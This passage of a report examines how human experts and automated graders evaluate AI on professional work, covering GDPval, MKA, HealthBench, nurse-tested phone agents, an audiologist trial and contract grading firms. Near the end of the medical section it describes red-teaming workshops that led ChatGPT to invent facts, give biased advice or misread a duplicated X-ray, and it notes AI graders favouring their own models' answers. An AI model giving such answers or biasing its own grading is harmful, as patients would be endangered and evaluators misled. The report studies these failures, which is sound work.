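The score also depends on whether the human experts used AI. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who worked without AI and experts who used it. By their AI judge's ratings, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the experts who used AI about half as often as it did those who didn't. A model that does well against professionals working without AI may therefore do much worse against the many who now use it.

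### What the experts rewarded

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written reasons to find out why the AI models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of bad formatting. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) adds that PDFs, spreadsheets and other non-text files made up more than 80 per cent of the finished products, and that Claude's advantage disappeared on plain text.

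Formatting alone could change the score. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers told it to convert its pages to images and check them before finishing, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The experts had good reason to penalize the squares, since no client would want them. But they judged appearance and substance together, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at accounting.

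GPT-5's losses also ranged from disputed verdicts to serious errors. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. Most often, these experts judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged it bad in about 26 per cent of ratings and catastrophic in 3 per cent. The catastrophic category was for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23 per cent of ratings, they thought GPT-5 should have won.

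### How often graders agree

That last figure is in line with how often GDPval's experts disagreed in general. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H, which is 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who judged the same work,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of experts scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they prefer opposite versions, and 0.5 if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. If two experts prefer the AI's version and a third calls a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 67 per cent. The average across GDPval was 71 per cent. Experts who flipped a coin and never called ties would average 50 per cent, so these experts disagreed a good deal. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time.

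Reported agreement is much higher in two other tests of professional work. For the first, *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, such as animations, building designs and data displays. Most came from freelancers, who received an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Three evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version of each project, and they agreed 94.4 per cent of the time.

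However, the best AI system of the time succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of projects, so evaluators could agree often by rejecting nearly everything. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 per cent of the work at random would agree 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95 per cent, of the time. The 94.4 per cent agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators could recognise good work, although the researchers checked every AI project that passed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI produces more complex work.

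When the evaluators had to say which of two AI versions was better, or call a tie, they gave the same answer 56.9 per cent of the time. This figure counts cases where only one evaluator called a tie as disagreements. Evaluators preferred opposite versions only 5.9 per cent of the time. Under GDPval's formula, agreement would be about 75 per cent, compared with 71 per cent in GDPval, so evaluators in the two projects seem to have agreed about equally often when they made comparisons.

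The highest figure comes from MKA, the Google DeepMind test that gives Singh and colleagues' study its name. It has 200 tasks in which the AI must read drawings, maps, scans or charts and usually produce a file. Professionals wrote an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria per task. On a sample of 50 tasks, three experts who didn't know which model had done the work agreed on 99.8 per cent of verdicts. The automated grader's verdicts matched theirs in 96.2 per cent of cases.

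| Test | Question for the grader | Agreement between people | Agreement between automated grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which version is better, or is it a tie? (half credit for a tie against a preference) | 71% | 66% |
| Remote Labor Index | Would a reasonable client accept this? | 94.4% | None used |
| Remote Labor Index | Which AI version is better, or is it a tie? (exact match only) | 56.9% | None used |
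| MKA | Does the work meet this criterion? | 99.8% | 96.2% |

MKA's experts weren't necessarily better judges than GDPval's. Each criterion states the right value or the required feature, so the expert mostly has to check whether it is there. Singh and colleagues say they would expect near-perfect agreement on such objective checks. The sample also left out the less important criteria.

### What narrow criteria leave out

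One MKA task is to write a report on which council buildings in Nottingham are most suitable for solar panels. Two experts will nearly always agree on whether the table lists the right five buildings, but they could easily disagree on whether the report is clear enough for the council to act on.

A developer can raise agreement between experts by dropping that kind of question. Suppose two experts agree on 19 of a rubric's 20 criteria but disagree on whether they would send the report to the client. Dropping that criterion would raise their agreement from 95 to 100 per cent, but the rubric would no longer cover what may matter most to the client.

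When Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics, they found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement. This fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that models of people's preferences capture fewer unstated preferences when they give more weight to stated criteria.

GDPval may show a sign of the same loss. When Singh and colleagues removed Gemini 4 Carbon's image-viewing tool, its rubric score on GDPval tasks stayed almost exactly the same, at 88.2 per cent. They attribute this to the important information in those tasks being in spreadsheets and readable text. Yet human experts had rated GPT-5 higher after it began to check its pages as images. The rubrics may give few points for the polish that experts notice when they compare two documents side by side, or the newer model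 may be able to lay out a page without looking at it.

Expert comparisons can capture qualities that nobody has written down, but only in the tasks the experts see. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or involve personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also put the full context into each request. Experts rated 89 per cent of the requests as well specified, but most requests from a boss or client are probably not.

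When the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the models seemed weaker in occupations where people have to build relationships over time or infer what a client wants. A score of 74 per cent therefore applies to the work left after someone has written a good brief, and writing that brief can take much of a professional's skill.

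### How blind were the graders?

Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the style or content of the work, and they acknowledge that graders may still have recognised AI work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The black squares in GPT-5's work would have been another clue. The researchers do not estimate how often graders guessed correctly.

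The effect depends on how often graders recognise AI work and what they do when they recognise it. Suppose they recognise it in a share r of comparisons, and then turn a share b of its wins and ties into losses. If recognition has nothing to do with quality,

measured score = true score × (1 − r × b)

Suppose a model's work merits a win or tie in 60 per cent of comparisons. If graders recognise its work in 40 per cent of comparisons and turn a quarter of those wins and ties into losses, its measured score is 0.60 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.25), or 54 per cent.

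The bias would be smaller if graders mostly recognised the model's worst work, because that work would have lost anyway. If the model deserved to win or tie only 40 per cent of the comparisons in which they recognised it, the score would fall only to 56 per cent. Graders who admire AI could push the score up. If they turned a quarter of the model's losses into wins in the comparisons where they recognised it, the original example would give 64 per cent.

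Incomplete blinding can also change the ranking of models. Suppose a second model would also score 60 per cent under complete blinding, but its style is less distinctive, so graders recognise it in only 10 per cent of comparisons. Its measured score would be 58.5 per cent, 4.5 points higher than the first model's, even though the two are equally good. Telling a model to avoid em dashes might therefore raise its score without improving its work.

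A high score limits how far graders biased against AI can have lowered it. If a model wins or ties 74 per cent of comparisons and all the bias is against it, graders can have wrongly marked it as the loser in at most the other 26 per cent. For the 47.6 per cent in the first results, the limit is 52.4 per cent, which leaves room for much more bias. A high score does not rule out bias in the AI's favour.

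### A developer that runs its own test

OpenAI paid the experts and had an interest in the results. The comparisons were blinded, so an expert who wanted to please OpenAI would first have had to recognise its model's work. The payment therefore probably had little effect on individual judgments. OpenAI had more influence over the design of the test, including which occupations to cover, which tasks to leave out, and which scores to publish.

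The best evidence against favouritism is that OpenAI published results in which a competitor came first, which TechRadar reported under the headline *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI rigged the test for its own models or hid unwelcome results, at least in 2025. The design could still have favoured OpenAI, because Claude could have won by more on different tasks.

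It is also weaker evidence about later scores. Once a test exists, its owner can train models to do well on that kind of work, even without using the test's tasks. By March 2026 an OpenAI model was in first place, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* comments that this is to be expected on a company's own benchmarks. The lead could also reflect a real advantage in the work tested.

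A developer can also stop reporting a test. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead reports other tests, including Agents' Last Exam, on which the model scored 59.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 per cent. OpenAI used the same exam to promote GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

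One innocent explanation is that models already win or tie about 85 per cent of the time, which leaves the test little room to show progress. But on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor, so readers who saw only OpenAI's announcement would have missed a possible weakness. Having an outside organisation run the same test on every new model reduces this problem.

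As precautions, Google DeepMind had Artificial Analysis host MKA's public ranking and used an OpenAI model as the automated grader to avoid favouring Gemini. Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon second, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models, so there was no obvious sign that the grader favoured OpenAI's model.

### Replacing the experts with automated graders

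Cost is the main reason to replace expert graders. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average first review of a task at 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. At that price, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000.

Checking is also expensive when professionals use AI at work. The researchers considered a professional who asks an AI to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If w is the AI's win rate,

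expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes for work that took people an average of 404 minutes, so it was about 90 times faster. But a professional also needs about 109 minutes to review the output. With a win rate of 39 per cent, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working by hand. Using a model at that speed with a win rate below about 28 per cent would take longer on average than working by hand. This assumes that the professional starts again after every failure, and someone who could repair the AI's draft would save more time.

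OpenAI offered its automated grader to the public as a cheaper option, though Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human experts. The grader can't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it has no internet access and can run only one programming language. It is also based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that AI models favour their own answers. But experts also agreed less with one another about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a human's, so grading becomes less reliable as models get closer to professional standards.

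Agreement rates don't show whether a grader's errors favour one side, so the 5-point gap between 71 and 66 per cent doesn't establish that the automated grader is almost as good as an expert. Suppose there are no ties, and a grader disagrees with the experts in 34 per cent of comparisons. If its errors are evenly balanced, a model that wins 50 per cent of comparisons by the experts' judgement will still score 50. If they all favour the model, it will score 84 with the same rate of agreement. A developer can check for this bias by having experts grade a sample of the same work, and can then correct the automated scores.

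Zeinali and colleagues found that three AI judges from different companies gave the same verdict in 72 to 77 per cent of comparisons. Like human graders, though, the judges could be agreeing because they share a bias, so their agreement isn't enough to show that the verdicts are right.

MKA replaces experts to a greater extent than GDPval does, because an automated grader produces all the final scores. Professionals still spend three to eight hours preparing each task, including doing the work themselves and writing the criteria. They also graded the 50-task sample used to test the automated grader. The grader passed 7.1 per cent of the criteria that most experts had failed and failed 2.1 per cent of those that most experts had passed, so it was slightly more lenient than the experts.

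This arrangement removes the displacement conflict from the final marking, since the grader has no job to protect. A professional could still write criteria that favour human strengths, but a second expert reviews each task. The greater drawback is that the experts must predict what could go wrong. MKA's grader receives the finished work and the criteria but not the original files, so if a report contains an invented figure that no criterion mentions, the grader has nothing to check it against. An accountant comparing two reports with the source files open might notice it.

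## Doctors and nurses testing clinical AI

For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote the criteria and an AI model applied them to answers to health questions. Google DeepMind later divided the work in the same way when it built MKA. Other developers and researchers have asked clinicians to play patients on the phone, to score consultations, or to make a model fail.

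### How HealthBench turns physicians' judgement into points

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. Each ends with a question for the model to answer, and physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. TechRound reports that the checklists contain 48,562 criteria in all, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to check which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

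Suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether to let him sleep. A physician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Explains what to do until it arrives | +5 |
| Uses words that a layperson understands | +3 |
| Suggests that waiting until morning may be safe | −8 |

A clear answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but doesn't explain what to do in the meantime earns 13 of the 18 available points, or 0.72. Adding that the father can wait until morning if the pain eases loses 8 points, which lowers the score to 5 of 18, or 0.28. Such penalties are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, and about three in ten described something the answer should avoid.

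### How far the physicians agreed

OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed the 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

The physicians said the answer met the criterion 77 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65 per cent agreement. Their agreement, corrected for chance, is roughly 0.36, twice that of the specialists who graded MYCIN. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and both figures ranged from 55 to 75 per cent on OpenAI's own measure. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 as a grader on a sample of the same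 data and got almost the same result.

Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis also partly tests whether physicians marked AI answers down because they felt their jobs were threatened. If only some physicians had done this, they should have been consistently stricter than the others. But differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. A bias that all the physicians shared would not show up in this figure.

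Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Giving graders fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3 per cent of its variation.

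### Physicians compete with the models

OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions themselves. The Decoder reports that in tests from September 2024, physicians who edited a model's answers improved them, and physicians who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the new models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers.

OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally answer medical questions by writing chat messages. A long checklist also favours thorough answers, so a physician who writes only the two most important sentences can lose points for leaving out the rest. GPT-4.1 also graded all the answers, including its own.

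Physicians could still judge models that fairly outperformed them, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. A physician writing a checklist may also include points they would forget in a reply. But editing also tests judgement, since the editor has to find what is wrong. As the answers improve, physicians will find less to correct. They may then be more useful for deciding what a good answer must contain and for finding the rare dangerous one, provided they keep the skill to do so. Research on endoscopists gives some reason to doubt that they will. Dangerous answers were still too common in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench scores fell by a third in the worst case, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies.

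In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test based on the work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, had at least three physicians write and revise the rubric for each of 525 examples. They also collected answers from physicians in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and could search the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

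| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test and sells the winning product. However, Hicks and colleagues chose many examples because the company's recent models had done poorly on them, which should have helped the physicians and the other companies' models.

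Physicians have since preferred a model's answers when they judged them directly. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers, some from models and some from other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found that the model missed warning signs, or failed to ask for information it needed, less often than the physicians did. OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. If it did, any wish to protect the profession was too weak to reverse the result, but a wish to please OpenAI could have raised the model's ratings.

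### Nurses test automated phone calls

Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, sells AI agents that phone patients to check on them after treatment, explain instructions and handle administrative tasks. For *Polaris* (2024), a paper on an early version, the company recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians. Nurses played patients, took calls from the agent and rated it on criteria such as bedside manner and medical safety. Sixty of them also spoke to human nurses who had the same patient information and goals for the call as the agent. The company's researchers concluded that the agent performed about as well as the human nurses overall. The testers knew they would be talking to an AI, so pride in their profession or enthusiasm for the product could have affected their ratings.

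The company later described a much larger programme in *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. Its four stages were preparation, review, correction of faults, and continued monitoring. The review stage had three tiers. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) explains that clinicians in the first tier talked to the agent and flagged anything unsafe, and that emergency and primary-care physicians in the third made the final decision on complicated cases.

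The RWE-LLM paper reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated more than 307,000 calls, or about 49 each. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* gives slightly different totals of 6,527 clinicians and 306,965 calls for what seems to be the same programme. In the later *Built For Trust*, Hippocratic AI claims more than 7,500 clinicians and 725,000 test calls.

Even this much testing can miss serious errors that are rare but still matter when a system talks to millions of people. If testers heard no errors of a given kind in 307,000 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 307,000, or roughly one in 100,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The company now counts more than 200 million interactions with patients, and at that rate about 2,000 of them would contain the error. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 307,000 calls covered four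 versions of the system and testers can miss faults.

What a pass means also depends on the pass mark. Blocking a release over one dangerous instruction in 10,000 calls is much stricter than requiring the new version to beat the old one. A company that sets the rule after seeing the results can always choose one that its product passes.

Hippocratic AI designed the test, hired the testers and published the results itself when it launched its Polaris 3.0 system. The testers therefore had a financial conflict of interest, whatever the fee. This may have done little harm in the first tier, where their job was to flag problems, but a clinician who hoped for more work still had to guess how many flags the company wanted. An outside body could estimate how many faults the testers let through by listening to a random sample of the calls they didn't flag.

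### What the nurses' unions object to

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has organised more than 20 demonstrations over AI in hospitals. In Value the Markets' *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Michelle Mahon of the union says that "the entire ecosystem is designed to automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers." The article also reports that Hippocratic AI at first advertised its agents at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a nurse, and later dropped the comparison.

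Second, the union wants hospitals to stop using AI tools that nobody has proved safe and equitable. In *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, Mahon told Fierce Healthcare that claims of improved safety had no evidence behind them. A survey by National Nurses United found that AI often contradicted nurses' clinical judgement, and the union called for an immediate pause. Third, it wants nurses to have power over the tools, including a say in how hospitals use them and protection from discipline for overruling them.

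These disputes have since become part of wider disputes over pay. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes striking nurses in New York with signs that read "Pay me like one of your AI robots". The American Nurses Association, a professional body, took a milder position in 2026 and asked for nurse-led guardrails.

Hippocratic AI says publicly that its agents support clinical teams and never replace them. According to the company, the agents do not diagnose or prescribe, and they hand the call to a human nurse when necessary. This addresses concerns about safety better than concerns about jobs, because hospitals decide how many nurses to employ, and a hospital that automates its follow-up calls may need fewer people to make them.

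The union also has a conflict of interest, since its members could lose work to the software, and its survey deserves the same caution as the company's tests. But its demand for proof before use is reasonable. The testing programme also doesn't resolve the objection about jobs, because the testers judged whether calls were safe, not whether hospitals should replace nurses with software. Nurses who strongly opposed the idea had little reason to sign up, so the participation of thousands of nurses doesn't show that the profession agreed to the product's use.

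### Audiologists who preferred the machine

Audiologists, who test hearing and treat hearing loss, gave a clearer verdict because the researchers hid which consultations came from the AI. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used 58 cases from teaching materials, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. An AI model played the patient and gave test results only when asked. For each case, the AI audiologist and one of 17 human audiologists each consulted with the patient by text, with the same information and 30-turn limit.

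Four practising audiologists then scored the transcripts on 21 items, from taking the patient's history to recommending treatment. The researchers removed anything that identified the source, put every transcript in the same format and had two raters score each one. Some raters had also supplied human consultations, but none scored their own.

The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the humans 2.96. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases and on 20 of the 21 items. The exception was avoiding invented facts, where the difference was not significant. Its biggest advantages were in giving patients a written plan and involving them in decisions, which a busy audiologist typing to a simulated patient may well skip. But it also did better on one safety measure, referring patients onward when appropriate. Both raters judged that the humans had failed to do this in 17 cases and the AI in one.

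Agreement between raters was moderate. The reliability of a single rater's overall score was 0.57, where 1 means that raters give identical scores. Averaging two raters' scores raises this to (2 × 0.57) ÷ (1 + 0.57), or about 0.73. All four raters put the AI ahead, by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points. When one rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI got the higher score in 107 of 115 pairs.

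The raters' interest in protecting their jobs can't explain this result, since it would have lowered the AI's scores. Blinding often fails with clinical text. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study in which physicians beat ChatGPT at advising on medicines, reports that all three evaluators could reliably tell the two apart and acknowledges that this may have biased the scores. Li and colleagues' raters may also have guessed which transcripts came from the AI, but if they did, they still preferred the AI's.

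It is less certain that the AI is a better audiologist. The researchers had built it by running it through 73 practice cases, scoring it on the same 21-item rubric and turning the lessons into 19 written rules, some of which match rubric items almost directly. The human audiologists never saw the rubric, which gave the AI an advantage in the scoring. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that blinding can't solve it, because the raters used the rubric too.

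They also found rules that clinicians would have to correct before real use. One rule bars the AI from referring a patient urgently again once a specialist has seen a new symptom, with no exception if the patient gets worse. This could delay treatment for sudden hearing loss. They could see this danger by reading the rules, but not from the AI's referral scores, which were very high in the 58 cases.

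### What clinicians find when they try to break a model

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Stanford in which 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals wrote 376 realistic requests that they thought might make ChatGPT fail. They worked at tables, each with at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The researchers gave each request to four versions of ChatGPT. Medical students reviewed all 1,504 responses and judged 20.1 per cent inappropriate.

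About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors or inventions. A third showed bias, such as different advice for patients of different races, about a quarter could have harmed a patient, and a tenth violated privacy. Some responses had more than one of these problems. The models often missed what a clinician would infer. For example, one model stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although the patient's record listed a caesarean section. Newer versions were not always safer. For 81 requests that GPT-3.5 had handled well, at least one later model gave an inappropriate response.

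For *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour workshop for 46 people, 18 with a clinical background. They found 32 requests that led to potentially harmful answers. The most common faults were inventing facts, misreading images, fixating on a misleading detail and getting medical facts wrong. One participant uploaded the same spinal X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described how much straighter the spine had become.

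All these models are now old, and neither figure measures how often a model fails in ordinary use. The Decoder reports that physicians who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in their everyday work before its launch in 2026 rated all but about 28 of 6,924 responses (99.6 per cent) safe and accurate. The model was much newer than those at Stanford, but the physicians were also using it for ordinary work rather than trying to make it fail.

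Neither workshop had a comparison group without clinical training, so they can't show that laypeople would have found fewer faults. Chang and colleagues observed that clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants knew how to push a model to its limits, which suggests that the two groups find different faults. A layperson could have checked the X-ray trick but might not have thought to ask a model to compare two scans.

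Clinicians may also miss faults that patients would trigger. *MedRiskEval* (2025) criticises both workshops for testing only from the expert's point of view. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) reports a similar problem among teachers who built chatbots for students. Their tests covered 91 per cent of the ways they wanted students to use the chatbots, but only 26 per cent of the ways students tried to misuse them, such as getting them to give the answers. The teachers had assumed students would cooperate. A nurse who plays a patient may likewise describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.

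### Why a reported fault is easier to trust than a grade

As with the errors that translators mark, other people can confirm a specific fault more easily than a low score. If a nurse reports that an AI agent told a patient to double a dose, anyone can listen to the recording and ask a pharmacist whether the dose was dangerous, so she would gain little by inventing a fault. She could still exaggerate how serious a real fault was, so a second clinician should rate the severity.

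Repeating the request is a weaker check than keeping the record, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated all their requests two to four months later, and some faults did not recur even in the model that first produced them. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A single attempt will usually miss a fault that appears in one answer in ten, but 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of finding it.

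A missing flag is much harder to check. If the nurse hears the dangerous instruction and flags nothing, the call looks the same as a safe one, whether she kept quiet on purpose or didn't notice. Clinicians have more reason than most evaluators to speak up, because a patient could be hurt, but a developer can't assume they all will.

If two people review the same calls separately, their reports give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one reports 40 faults and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the faults the first one reported. If that reviewer catches half of all faults, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different faults, so about 10 remain. This works when reviewers overlook faults independently. If both withhold the same kind of fault, it appears on neither list and the estimate is too low.

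## Contract experts paid to grade AI for its developers

Hippocratic AI recruited its own nurses and doctors. But makers of general-purpose models need experts from hundreds of occupations, often for only a few weeks, so they buy much of this work from companies with large pools of contractors, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares these suppliers to Uber and reports that some bankers, lawyers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour through them. Contractors can lose this income from one day to the next, so they have a strong reason to deliver whatever the supplier seems to reward.

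### Mercor and its competitors

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. According to Josh Dzieza's March 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, so many AI developers asked it for professionals that it switched to producing training data. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers. On 10 November 2026, chief executive Brendan Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double that of a year earlier. He says Mercor's network includes more than five million experts. He also said that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

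Few of those five million can be working at any one time. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) cites financial documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from makers of large general-purpose models. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). That is roughly $16 million a week, which would be about $3 each if shared among five million people. Mercor says around 30,000 people work on its platform each week. They would earn an average of about $525 each, or six hours' pay at the average rate of $86 an hour that the company advertises.

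The other suppliers also have far more people than work. Scale AI runs a platform called Outlier, and Surge AI runs one called Data Annotation Tech. Handshake began as a job site for people early in their careers. In August 2025 it reported that job postings had fallen by more than 16 per cent in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26 per cent. It began directing job seekers to AI training work the same year.

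OpenAI's Project Mercury is an example of the better-paid work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that more than 100 former investment bankers were earning $150 an hour to write prompts and build spreadsheets for deals such as share listings and restructurings. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took tests on financial statements and modelling. Those accepted delivered about one spreadsheet a week and corrected it in response to a reviewer's comments before it went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts. The work was mostly the kind that banks give to their most junior staff, so former bankers might have had little personal stake in whether it was automated.

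### From interview to rubric

Angelo reports that applicants to Mercor also begin with an AI interview, which staff then review. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms. One of them, Katya, had moved from journalism into content marketing before AI automated much of that too. Mercor's AI interviewer, Melvin, asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, the company offered her a contract on the condition that she pass a background check and install monitoring software.

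On her first project, hundreds of people wrote requests for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist, or rubric, of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On such projects, some contractors grade the rubrics, others use them to grade a model's answers, and others write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer as if they were the chatbot thinking to itself. For the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers or consultants spend days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of an imaginary company. Another team then looks for tasks in this simulated office that the model can't do.

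Managers call the developer only "the client", and contractors aren't allowed to name it, even to colleagues. This could make grading slightly fairer, because contractors can't easily favour a developer if they don't know whose model they're grading. But they also can't decide whether they object to what the client is building, or show their work to another employer. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives developers their power over pay.

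Projects can stop without warning. Katya's project paused two days after she started and ended a few days later. Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, was one of about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta. Mercor had told them the project would last until the end of 2025, but ended it in early November and invited them to do the same job for 24 per cent less pay. Much of this happens because developers order a batch of data, see how it affects the model, and then change the request, cancel it or switch suppliers. Mercor replied to Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

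Pay also varies enormously with the type of work:

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Former bankers on Project Mercury, 2025 | $150 |
| Finance experts on Mercor, January 2026 | Up to $150 |
| Average on Mercor, by its own account, January 2026 | $86 |
| Copywriting job that led Katya to Mercor | From $45 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, 2025 | $21, then $16 |
| Bilingual experts on Mercor, January 2026 | From $10 |

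A few people earn far more, as much as $1,000 an hour according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

### Why people take the work

Most of the workers in Dzieza's report needed the money, and several had lost work to AI. Chris drafted episodes of a reality-TV show until its makers began using ChatGPT instead. Lindsay had lost 85 per cent of her work in a year and swallowed her "hatred" to sign up. An Emmy-winning documentary-maker told another contractor he felt he was being "handed a shovel and told to dig" his own grave.

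Journalists give similar reasons. In February 2025, Nieman Lab found that some, including reporters with more than ten years' experience, had joined Outlier because staff jobs and freelance assignments were disappearing.

Some contractors like the work. Katya had fun experimenting with the models and thought her first project was well paid, "like having a real job". A playwright was making $10,000 a month, and a chemist had also found work singing and demonstrating poker. Contractors can work from home, and Angelo reports that some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. Satisfied contractors may be more common than Dzieza's interviews suggest, since people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. But nearly all the workers he spoke to said pay fell and demands rose as projects continued, so even those who enjoyed the work at first could end up grading under pressure.

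### How pay rules can change a grade

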